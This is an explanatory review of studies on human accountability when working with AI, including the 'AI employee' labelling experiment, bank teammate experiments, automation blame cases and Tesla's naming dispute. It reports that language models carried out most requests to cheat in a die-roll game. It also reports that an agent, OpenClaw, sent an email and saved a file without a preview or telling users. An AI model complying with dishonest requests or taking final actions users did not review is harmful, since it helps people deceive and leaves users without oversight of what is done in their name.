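The model has no human × chart interaction term, so it treats the difference between the two kinds of company as the same for managers who read about a human as for those who read about a tool, and estimates it from both groups together. But in companies with AI on the chart, managers seem to have checked the human's drafts slightly better than the tool's, so including the human group makes the drop for ALEX-3 look larger. A rough reconstruction from the published estimates suggests that comparing ALEX-3 directly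 with the tool in these companies would give a drop of 5 or 6 points instead of 7. With about 55 managers in each group, the margin of error would be 7 or 8 points either way, so this drop might well not be statistically significant.

If the model is accepted as it stands, the published standard errors imply these approximate p-values for the extra effect in companies with AI on the chart: 0.004 for requests for review, 0.03 for F1, 0.06 for the manager's own share of accountability, and 0.08 for the AI's share. A standard correction for testing these four outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and only the result for requests for review would pass.

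The F1 result would be more convincing if the split by organizational chart had been publicly preregistered. Wiles and colleagues registered the experiment three days before it opened, and the final groups are close to the planned 260 managers each. But the public part of the registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, doesn't mention organizational charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. The entry does list field of work, how often a manager reviews others' work, and daily use of AI as characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups. Heil notes that the split by organizational chart was not the main one they had preregistered. They had an argument for why charts should matter, so they probably didn't just search the data for a subgroup that worked. Even so, a chance finding is more likely here than it would be for a publicly preregistered comparison.

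The pattern in this subgroup may also have a cause other than the charts. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, working in technology and working for a large company did not produce the same pattern. But companies with AI on their charts differed in other ways. Their leaders were about twice as likely to present AI as a teammate (51% compared with 24%), and more of their participants were managers rather than directors or executives (43% compared with 30%). A company could test whether the chart itself matters by adding its AI agent to the charts of randomly chosen teams and planting errors in the work of all its teams.

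### What else the prompts changed

Besides the word "employee", the prompts differed in who did the drafting and how long the AI had been in use. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the tool was new. Either difference could affect checking.

A manager might reasonably check a new tool closely and relax after six months without trouble. According to Dunham, Wiles thinks managers assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, which is a similar inference. The lack of an average effect suggests that the six months made little difference to most people. But managers who already work alongside AI agents may have given the six months more weight, because they know that companies test these systems and fix their faults over time.

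To separate the effect of the role label from that of experience, researchers would need two more versions of the prompt, one with an AI tool that the team has used for six months and one with an AI employee that arrived last week. If managers checked both six-month systems less carefully than both new ones, experience would explain the result better than the label.

The results for Alex, the human employee, also count against the spreadsheet explanation. If managers check a draft less carefully because an employee wrote it, they should have had lower F1 scores on Alex's drafts than on the tool's. Across the whole sample, their scores were the same for both. In companies with AI on the chart, they scored about 5 points higher on Alex's drafts, though that difference is uncertain.

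Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a person. A manager can train a human employee or give them a bad review, so finding Alex's mistakes has some purpose. The results slightly support this idea, since managers who read about Alex were about 8 points more willing to give feedback or coaching than those who read about the tool, while ALEX-3 produced no clear change. Managers may instead have checked Alex carefully because the prompt called him a recent hire. Either way, the fact that the work was someone else's can't fully explain how carefully managers checked it.

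The researchers also ran the analysis with the human employee as the point of comparison, and they present the result as evidence that the effect is specific to AI employees. The extra effects of ALEX-3 in companies with AI on the chart are identical to those in the main analysis, down to the standard errors, because changing the point of comparison only rewrites the same equation. The second analysis therefore adds no new evidence that managers in these companies treat ALEX-3 differently from Alex.

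### Asking someone else to look

After the review, managers could ask for someone else to check the documents. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone did (98% of those in the tool group whose companies have no AI on the chart). The researchers then turned the request into a bet. Managers who asked for another check won three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

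In companies that list AI on the organizational chart, 50% of managers asked for further review when the drafts came from a tool, and about 72% did when they came from an AI "employee" called ALEX-3. Matthew Kropp, a BCG partner and co-author of the study, called this "passing the buck" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Wiles told Dunham that managers don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that checking it is no longer their job.

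The bet makes this interpretation less certain. These managers caught about 37% of the errors in the tool's drafts and 30% in ALEX-3's, so most of them would have gained tickets by asking for another look at the documents. Wiles and colleagues also recorded whether each manager made the choice that would earn more tickets. In these companies, the ALEX-3 label raised the share who did by about 17 percentage points, even though managers caught fewer errors with that label.

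The managers may have asked for another review for the wrong reason. If they had asked because they knew their own review was poor, they should also have felt less confident about signing off, but the researchers found no clear change in confidence. In the later version that Heil summarizes, Wiles and colleagues suggest that asking for another review creates a record that the manager didn't sign off alone and may reduce the blame for any remaining errors. A manager with that motive would have little reason to feel less confident.

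For the company, what matters is how many errors are left at the end. The experiment can't show this, because nobody carried out the second reviews, but the averages allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a second reviewer finds 37% of the errors the manager missed:

AI tool: 0.37 + 0.50 × (0.63 × 0.37) = 0.49

ALEX-3: 0.30 + 0.72 × (0.70 × 0.37) = 0.49

On these assumptions, the company catches about half the errors under either label. Checking takes more of other people's time under the ALEX-3 label, because 22 more managers in every 100 ask for a second review. Kropp also complains of extra work. The result would be worse for ALEX-3 if the second reviewer also checked less carefully, either because a manager had already read the document or because it came from an "AI employee".

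### Who managers say is accountable

In companies with AI on the organization chart, the ALEX-3 label reduced the share of accountability that managers gave themselves from 51 points out of 100 to about 42 and raised the AI's share from 19 to about 27. Managers still held themselves more accountable than the AI. In contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests that people assign more responsibility to a person who works with an AI.

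The fall in the manager's share is consistent with the idea that managers check less because they feel less accountable, but it doesn't establish this, because the managers divided the points after the review. A manager who had rushed through the five documents and suspected they had missed a lot might prefer to hold ALEX-3 responsible for the errors. Poor checking would then have caused the shift in accountability. Asking half the managers about accountability before the review could help test this, although the question might make them more careful.

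The comparison with Alex again fits the explanation poorly. Managers gave themselves 56 points on average when a human had written the drafts and 59 when they had used a tool, so having a subordinate do the work hardly reduced their own share. The team's share rose from 21 points with the tool to 35 with a human, presumably because Alex is on the team, but most of that increase came from the points that other managers had given to the AI tool.

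### "18% fewer errors"

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp and three colleagues. It refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and states that they identified 18% fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee". It leaves out the experiment's most important limit, which is that this drop comes from the minority of managers whose companies already list AI agents, probably fewer than 200 people across all three groups. Among all the managers surveyed, recall fell by less than 1%.

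The 18% is close to the March draft's figures for these companies, where F1 falls by 16% and recall falls by 7 points from 37%, or about 19%. "Fewer errors" describes recall better than F1, so BCG may have used recall from another version of the analysis. The exact figure matters much less than which managers it applies to.

In *Fortune*, Rogelberg also presents the drop as applying to everyone who read about an AI employee, and the headline says that AI employees make human workers "sloppier and lazier". Dunham and Krass both explain that the effect appeared only in the subgroup. But Krass calls it a 16% reduction in "monitoring intensity", which sounds like time or effort, although the researchers measured accuracy.

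According to Rogelberg, participants who read about an AI employee were also 7% more concerned that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. The March draft doesn't support the claim about jobs. About 21% of managers in the tool group worried about job security, and the ALEX-3 label changed this by less than 1 percentage point. The draft does report more job worries and less trust among managers whose leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, but this is a correlation from the survey. Leaders who talk this way may also be planning to replace staff, which would worry people whatever the leaders called the software.

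The experiment found one effect of the label on attitudes across the whole sample. In the tool group, 58% of managers said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the share was 11 percentage points higher among those who had read about ALEX-3. This might encourage companies that use the label to get staff used to the idea, but the label didn't make managers any more eager to adopt AI tools.

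### Making someone answer for the work

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a human owner for each AI agent, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and prevent requests for a second review from replacing a careful first one. This advice is sensible even if the label has no effect, since somebody has to deal with the agent's mistakes, but the experiment didn't test it. All the managers who read about ALEX-3 also read that it reported directly to them, and in some companies that didn't keep their checking up to the same standard.

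Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes a more direct test of accountability. In one study, 400 people screened investments for a venture capital fund with an AI that the researcher presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. In another, 400 people moderated online content under the same two labels, with either low or high accountability. According to the title of the accompanying paper, humanlike framing "induces social loafing", and Nosratabadi describes the moderation study as replicating the main effect. The description gives no effect sizes and doesn't state whether high accountability removed the difference between the labels.

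That last result would matter most to a company that wants to keep the "teammate" label. Accountability could make everyone check more carefully and still leave people who work with a "teammate" behind those who work with a "tool". To show that it removes the effect of the label, the gap between the two has to shrink:

change in gap = (tool − teammate, low accountability) − (tool − teammate, high accountability)

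where each term is the average effort under that label. If Nosratabadi divided the 400 people equally, there were 100 in each of the four groups. Suppose the label has a medium effect of half a standard deviation when accountability is low and none when it is high. A study of this size would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change. If accountability only halved the effect, the chance would fall to about 24%, so a finding that accountability made no significant difference to the gap would not show that it doesn't help.

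## How responsible people feel when they work with an AI

Someone who works with an AI may have to judge their own responsibility, whereas newspaper readers and mock jurors judge strangers. Suppose a pharmacist in the pharmacy example read the chatbot's wrong answer and approved it. The pharmacist might feel responsible for putting a customer in hospital, or might feel that the chatbot was responsible.

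Psychologists have reasons to predict either reaction. People tend to credit themselves for successes and blame something else for failures, which psychologists call the *self-serving bias*. An AI is easy to blame because many people already distrust it and it has no career that blame could damage. But people may also see an AI as working within limits that others have set. The pharmacist, unlike the chatbot, could have refused to send the answer, and so may feel that the mistake was theirs. This second prediction depends on how autonomous the AI seems, which also helps explain why observers blame an AI more when it seems to have made its own choice.

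One experiment suggests that people use AI as an excuse. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who usually care about others' interests were more likely to involve the AI, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the difference. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. But because participants chose whether to involve the AI, some may have already decided to give little and then used it to justify that decision.

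### Bank errors and an AI teammate

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy and three colleagues report four experiments with 1,801 people and find evidence for the opposite prediction. Participants read about a two-member team that assesses loan applications at a bank. They were assigned at random to read about either a person working with an AI system or two people working together. An audit then found that the team had made an error but did not establish which member was at fault. Some participants imagined that they were on the team, and others judged an employee.

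Participants divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an equal split. The table shows the average score for the human they were judging.

| Experiment and error | Who was judged | Beside an AI | Beside a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discriminatory lending | Participants themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: Falsified financial information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
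| 2: Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: Loans that clients couldn't afford | Participants themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Participants themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, the human was given a larger share of the responsibility when working with an AI than with another human. The paper's summary gives the largest difference as 14.2 points, but its other statistics are consistent with 13.2. The effects range from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

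Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the effect is strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias. In the fourth experiment, the bias was still there, as participants took 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave Jo, whether the teammate was an AI or a human. But working with an AI raised both scores by a similar amount, so participants who imagined working with an AI took about as much responsibility as others gave Jo for an error made with a human colleague.

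In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility on average, but their answers varied widely. The standard deviation was 33 points, whereas answers spread evenly along the whole scale would have given about 29. So some participants must have taken nearly all the responsibility and others hardly any.

### More responsible, or only more responsible than the AI?

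The slider measures shares, so a person's score can change just because their partner is held more or less responsible, as with the pharmacy's share of the blame. Suppose a loan officer would rate their own responsibility at 60 out of 100 whether they worked with a human or an AI, and would rate the human's at 60 and the AI's at 40. The officer's share would be 50% with the human and 60% with the AI. That rise is about as large as the one in the experiments, yet the officer feels equally responsible in both teams. The experiments therefore show that people hold an AI less responsible than a human in the same position, but not that they feel more responsible themselves.

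Participants in the second experiment used three sliders, including one to indicate who should take most of the punishment. Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI in the ordinary sense, so participants may have moved that slider towards the human for reasons unrelated to fault. The difference was smallest in the first experiment, where participants judged only who was more responsible.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider an equal split the right answer, because participants had no information about which team member made the error. However, many people would expect a bank employee to supervise an AI but not an equal colleague. A participant who assumed this had a reason to take more of the responsibility.

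### Autonomy, mind and self-worth

To explain the effect, the researchers asked participants in the second experiment which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions alone. On a similar slider, the employee scored about 71 beside an AI and 53 beside another human. A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step such as this one. It multiplies two estimates:

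effect through autonomy = 17.6 × 0.30 = 5.3 points

Replacing the human teammate with an AI raised the employee's autonomy score by 17.6 points, and each additional point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility. Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that the AI added to the employee's responsibility on average.

The experiments gave less support to two other explanations. When an AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth, they might take responsibility for a mistake to show that they matter. But in the third experiment, participants felt no more threatened working with an AI than with a human colleague, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. In the fourth experiment, participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in the human teammate, but this perception didn't significantly predict how they divided responsibility.

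However, the test's design favoured autonomy over mind perception. Participants judged both autonomy and responsibility by comparing the two team members on a slider, and people often give similar answers to questions in the same format. They rated mind on a scale from 1 to 7, and only for the teammate. They also answered the autonomy questions after dividing the responsibility, so some may have rated the employee as more autonomous to justify the blame they had just assigned. A stronger test would vary the AI's autonomy, for instance by stating that it can approve loans without asking anyone.

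All four experiments used imagined errors at a bank, and none was preregistered. Participants risked nothing by taking responsibility, whereas a real loan officer might lose their job. But the effect appeared in every experiment, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These findings and those of the managers' experiment, in which some managers held themselves less accountable for an "AI employee's" drafts, can both be true because the comparisons differed. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI employee with a tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Someone can feel less responsible when working with an AI employee than when using a tool, but more responsible than when working with a human colleague. The bank experiments had no group that used the AI as a tool, so they don't show how calling it a "teammate" affects how responsible people feel.

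### Rules, examples and vague goals

People can also avoid responsibility by being vague about what they want. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that rewards lying. Participants saw and reported the results of ten die rolls, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. One group of the 597 participants made the reports themselves, and the others instructed a machine to make them.

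| How participants made the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

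The machine groups differed in the interface people used to give instructions, not in how the machine was labelled. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would cheat more with an "assistant" than with a "tool".

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without having to write an explicit lie such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". The researchers hadn't predicted that people who wrote explicit rules would be less honest than those who reported their own rolls, and vagueness doesn't explain that result. People may find it easier to write a dishonest rule once than to lie about each roll.

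When people had to put their wishes into words, they gave similar instructions to machines and humans. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more. In a fourth experiment, about declaring income for tax, people told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%. So a machine seems to be at most a slightly better excuse than a human agent. The dial was a much better excuse because it let people avoid saying what they wanted.

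Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60% to 95%. A person who asks a colleague to lie may have to reconsider if the colleague refuses, and these models refused less often than the human agents did.

The researchers also asked participants about moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the idea that people cheated more because they felt less responsible is an inference from their behavior. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the experiments, Köbis says responsibility lies first with the user, especially one who knowingly or subtly encourages a machine to behave unethically.

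### The feeling of having caused something

The *sense of agency* is psychologists' term for the experience of causing an outcome through one's own actions. It has two parts. The *feeling of agency* is the immediate impression that "I did that", such as when a light comes on as you press the switch. The *judgement of agency* is the conclusion people reach afterwards about who caused the outcome. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much they caused the outcome.

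They usually measure the feeling indirectly, through *intentional binding*. When people deliberately do something that has a clear effect, they tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they were. In simplified form:

binding = actual interval − estimated interval

Someone who presses a key and hears a tone 500 milliseconds later might estimate the gap at 420 milliseconds. This 80-millisecond underestimate, called binding, suggests that they felt they had caused the tone. When people don't act voluntarily, they tend to overestimate the gap.

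In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used this method to study people who give a computer an instruction. They adapted an earlier experiment in which one person's key press signalled a second person to press another key, which then had an effect. The first person seemed to feel agency over the second person's action, but neither felt it over the final effect. Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer that responded by speaking a command in a synthetic voice. Participants gave either a general instruction, by pressing the space bar, or a specific one, by pressing one of four arrow keys. A second experiment turned the task into a game to make the outcome matter more to them.

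Participants felt they had caused the computer's first response but not the final outcome. Even so, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility can't rely on the immediate feeling and should give them chances to think about what they have done. The result fits the dishonesty experiments, in which people cheated most when their instructions were least specific. But participants had nothing to be ashamed of in the game, and people may be less willing to see themselves as the cause when the outcome is a lie.

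In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, depending on whether enemies were present and how great the risk of collateral damage was. The version published in 2025 reports that the cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations. They rated themselves less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. Someone can therefore feel strongly that they are acting and still say that they are less responsible.

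These measures may not mean the same thing when people work with a machine as when they work with another person. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when two humans acted together but not when a human acted with a computer. If that holds generally, weak binding in an experiment with a computer doesn't show that people feel no agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the sense of agency as fallible, and suggests that people who use AI may feel less in control even if their actual control hasn't changed.

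Most of this research concerns physical actions such as pressing keys. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues that such work risks missing the stage at which people form their intentions, where generative AI increasingly influences them. For example, if an AI summarizes a loan application and recommends rejecting it, the loan officer who clicks "reject" knows who clicked but may be unsure whose decision it was.

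"Agency" can also mean a person's general ability to shape their life. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 people who used chatbots daily. Participants most often said that AI had made them more capable. One woman called her chatbot her "personal trainer", "nutritionist" and "advisor", and didn't describe it as a tool. But people who feel more capable because of a chatbot's advice may still not feel responsible when that advice is wrong.

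### An email sent without a preview

AI agents can now act on an instruction before the user has seen exactly what they will do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated several things from 1 to 5, including how well the task had gone and whether they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

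| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which is regret that an agent did more than the user would have authorized, even if it did the task well. Several students reacted similarly but more mildly when they found that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

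One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. Didion's results suggest a reason. The student gave a specific instruction with a meaningful outcome, so they could see afterwards that they had caused the outcome. But they may not have felt that they were sending an email when they typed the instruction. A preview with a "send" button would have let them decide separately whether to send it.

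The evidence that quality wasn't the problem is weaker than the researchers suggest. The students rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, and some may have wanted a preview because they thought the email could have been better. Also, the "ask first" rating measures what students wanted, which isn't quite the same as regret.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students lost trust because the email was irreversible and reached someone else, not because the stakes were high. But their design also classified the submission check as irreversible, and students trusted the agent with that. They may have trusted it because it only told them which file to submit and left the submission to them. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email may have stood out because it was the first time they saw the agent act outside the computer. The professor's address was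 a test account, so no real professor received the email.

The study shows that people who have just used an agent care about what it did without asking, which imagined scenarios about teammates can easily miss. Despite its title, the study didn't compare students who were told OpenClaw was an assistant with students who were told it was an actor, or measure whom students would hold responsible if the email caused trouble.

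### The moral crumple zone

People who take responsibility for what an AI did may take more than they should. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame a human operator who had only limited control over it, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

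One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

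Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response when a plane is losing lift. The computer then treated the extreme readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes, mainly monitoring the systems. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

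Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while that software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, may have been looking at a phone. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the driver.

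Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in its headline. Elish suggests that the technicians weren't blamed because investigators had months to find the fault before the accidents became widely known, and because the technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain.

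Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame for automated systems. They also don't establish how much blame would have been fair, since the operators and pilots did make serious mistakes. Her argument is consistent with experiments in which an active AI assistant lowers the blame on a driver, because the driver can be blamed less and still be blamed more than their control over the car justifies.

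Elish's argument is mainly about how the public judges operators, but the bank experiments suggest that operators might judge themselves in a similar way. Those experiments can't show that such self-blame is unfair, because participants didn't know how much control the human had. A better test would give people a real task with an AI, randomly vary whether they could have prevented its errors, and ask how responsible they felt. If those who couldn't have prevented the errors felt almost as responsible as those who could, the consequences could go beyond guilt, since Elish warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

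## Product names in driving automation

Like the operators in Elish's examples, drivers who use partial automation answer for a machine that performs most of the task. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment.

Engineers classify systems that steer and control speed under the driver's constant supervision as Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5, but carmakers use more appealing names. Nissan sells ProPILOT Assist and General Motors sells Super Cruise. Tesla sold Autopilot for more than a decade and still sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. Regulators have complained since at least 2016 that some of these names mislead drivers, who might then pay less attention.

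A product name can be false, unlike most of the wording in the experiments so far. "Full Self-Driving" is agentive framing because it describes the car as the driver, but it is also a claim about what the car can do. "Autopilot" is harder to classify. An aircraft's autopilot holds a course while the pilots monitor it, so the name suits a Level 2 system quite well for anyone who knows how pilots work. Other people may think an autopilot flies the plane alone.

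### What people expect from a name

Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, tested what drivers infer from these names. *What's in a Name?*, published in 2020, reports the results of a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and said what they thought was safe to do while each system was running. The interviewers did not name the carmaker or describe the system.

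When the system was called "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names (ProPILOT Assist, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus), 33% or fewer thought so. "Autopilot" also had the highest percentage for every other activity in the survey. For example, about 6% thought it would be safe to nap with "Autopilot" on, compared with 3% for the other names. Roughly 800 drivers heard each name, so the 15-point gap for taking hands off the wheel has a margin of error of about 5 points.

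The survey assigned the names at random, so the name caused the difference. But by 2018 many drivers had heard of Autopilot from the news or from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, so the survey measured the combined effect of the name and its reputation. An unknown carmaker using the same name might see a smaller effect. More permissive answers also weren't always wrong. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, so people who thought it unsafe to let go of the wheel there were being too cautious.

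Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, asked an online sample of drivers about 13 general terms for automation. For each term, they rated who was responsible for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring, from 1 (entirely the human driver) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). Separate ratings are useful because a Level 2 car does much of the steering but leaves the monitoring to the driver. Rating a Level 2 term at 5 may therefore be reasonable for steering, but it shows a misunderstanding if the rating is for monitoring. Nees found that several terms implied a division of work that didn't match their technical definitions.

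Neither study involved owners of these systems. A later IIHS survey covered about 600 owners, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Vice reported that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot had ranked first in the telephone survey but did not among owners, which suggests that the name was not the most important factor.

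Much besides the name differs between these owners:

- Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so its users have some reason to feel that the car drives itself.
- Super Cruise uses a camera to check that drivers are watching the road, while Autopilot in 2019 checked for hands on the wheel. Drivers may feel safer letting a car drive if they expect it to alert them when they look away.
- The systems may differ in how often they make mistakes, and drivers who rarely have to correct a system have little reason to keep watching it.
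- People who pay extra for the most advanced system on sale may trust technology more to begin with.
- Carmakers advertise differently, and Tesla's buyers had heard years of predictions from Musk.

The figure for ProPILOT Assist is low even though its name also contains "pilot". Perhaps "Assist" corrects the impression "pilot" gives, but Nissan's system may also do less, and a survey of owners can't separate the two effects.

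### From expectations to attention

No study seems to have changed only the name of a driving system and then recorded where drivers looked, whether they held the wheel or how quickly they took over. The closest is a road experiment from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the researchers randomly assigned people in the Washington area to one of two kinds of training on a car with Level 2 automation. One group was taught about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on the driver's responsibility and the system's limitations. The other was taught about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on what the system could do and how much work it would save. Participants answered questions about the system and then drove the car on a Maryland highway while a researcher observed them.

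The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concludes that even subtle differences in this kind of information can strongly influence what drivers expect and understand. The experiment changed the name together with the rest of the training, so it can't isolate the name's effect. It is also better evidence of what drivers believe than of how they behave, since they are likely to keep their eyes on the road when a researcher is watching, whatever they've been told.

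Drivers may be more or less careful than their beliefs about the system would suggest. A driver who thinks it safe to let go of the wheel may hold it anyway because the car beeps otherwise, and one who knows exactly what the system can't do may still glance at a phone after an uneventful hour. Names probably matter most in the first few drives, when drivers have little experience to go on and know least about when to intervene.

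A direct test would put drivers in the same car or simulator, randomly vary only the system's name, and measure how fast they respond when the system fails. If response times had a standard deviation of one second and the name "Autopilot" slowed drivers by 0.2 seconds, the effect size (Cohen's d) would be 0.2, which a small study could easily miss. But at 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 feet in 0.2 seconds, so a delay that small could still cause some crashes in a fleet of millions.

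### California's case against Tesla

Regulators can act against a product name for being misleading without showing that it changes how people drive. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences in November 2023.

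According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, rather than defending them as accurate. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech.

In June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed to the many disclosures telling drivers to supervise the system, and argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

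A five-day hearing followed in July 2025, and in November an administrative law judge, who decides disputes with state agencies, proposed a ruling against Tesla. The judge found both names misleading. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, quotes the ruling in *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026). The judge placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

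The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, according to its 16 December announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla could keep building cars, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations.

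In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

Tesla dropped the name that the judge considered merely ambiguous but kept most of the one that the judge called false. It changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", removing the word its lawyers had relied on and adding a warning in brackets that corrects the rest of the name. Researchers could use Teoh's method to test fairly cheaply whether drivers take more notice of "Full Self-Driving" or of "(Supervised)". The same problem arises with written warnings in chat products.

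Comparing American crashes before and after January 2026 is a poor way to measure the effect of the name, because Tesla also changed the product. It withdrew Autopilot and, around the same time, made Full Self-Driving available only by subscription, at $99 a month. Some drivers lost a system and others switched to a different one.

### Whether anyone was confused

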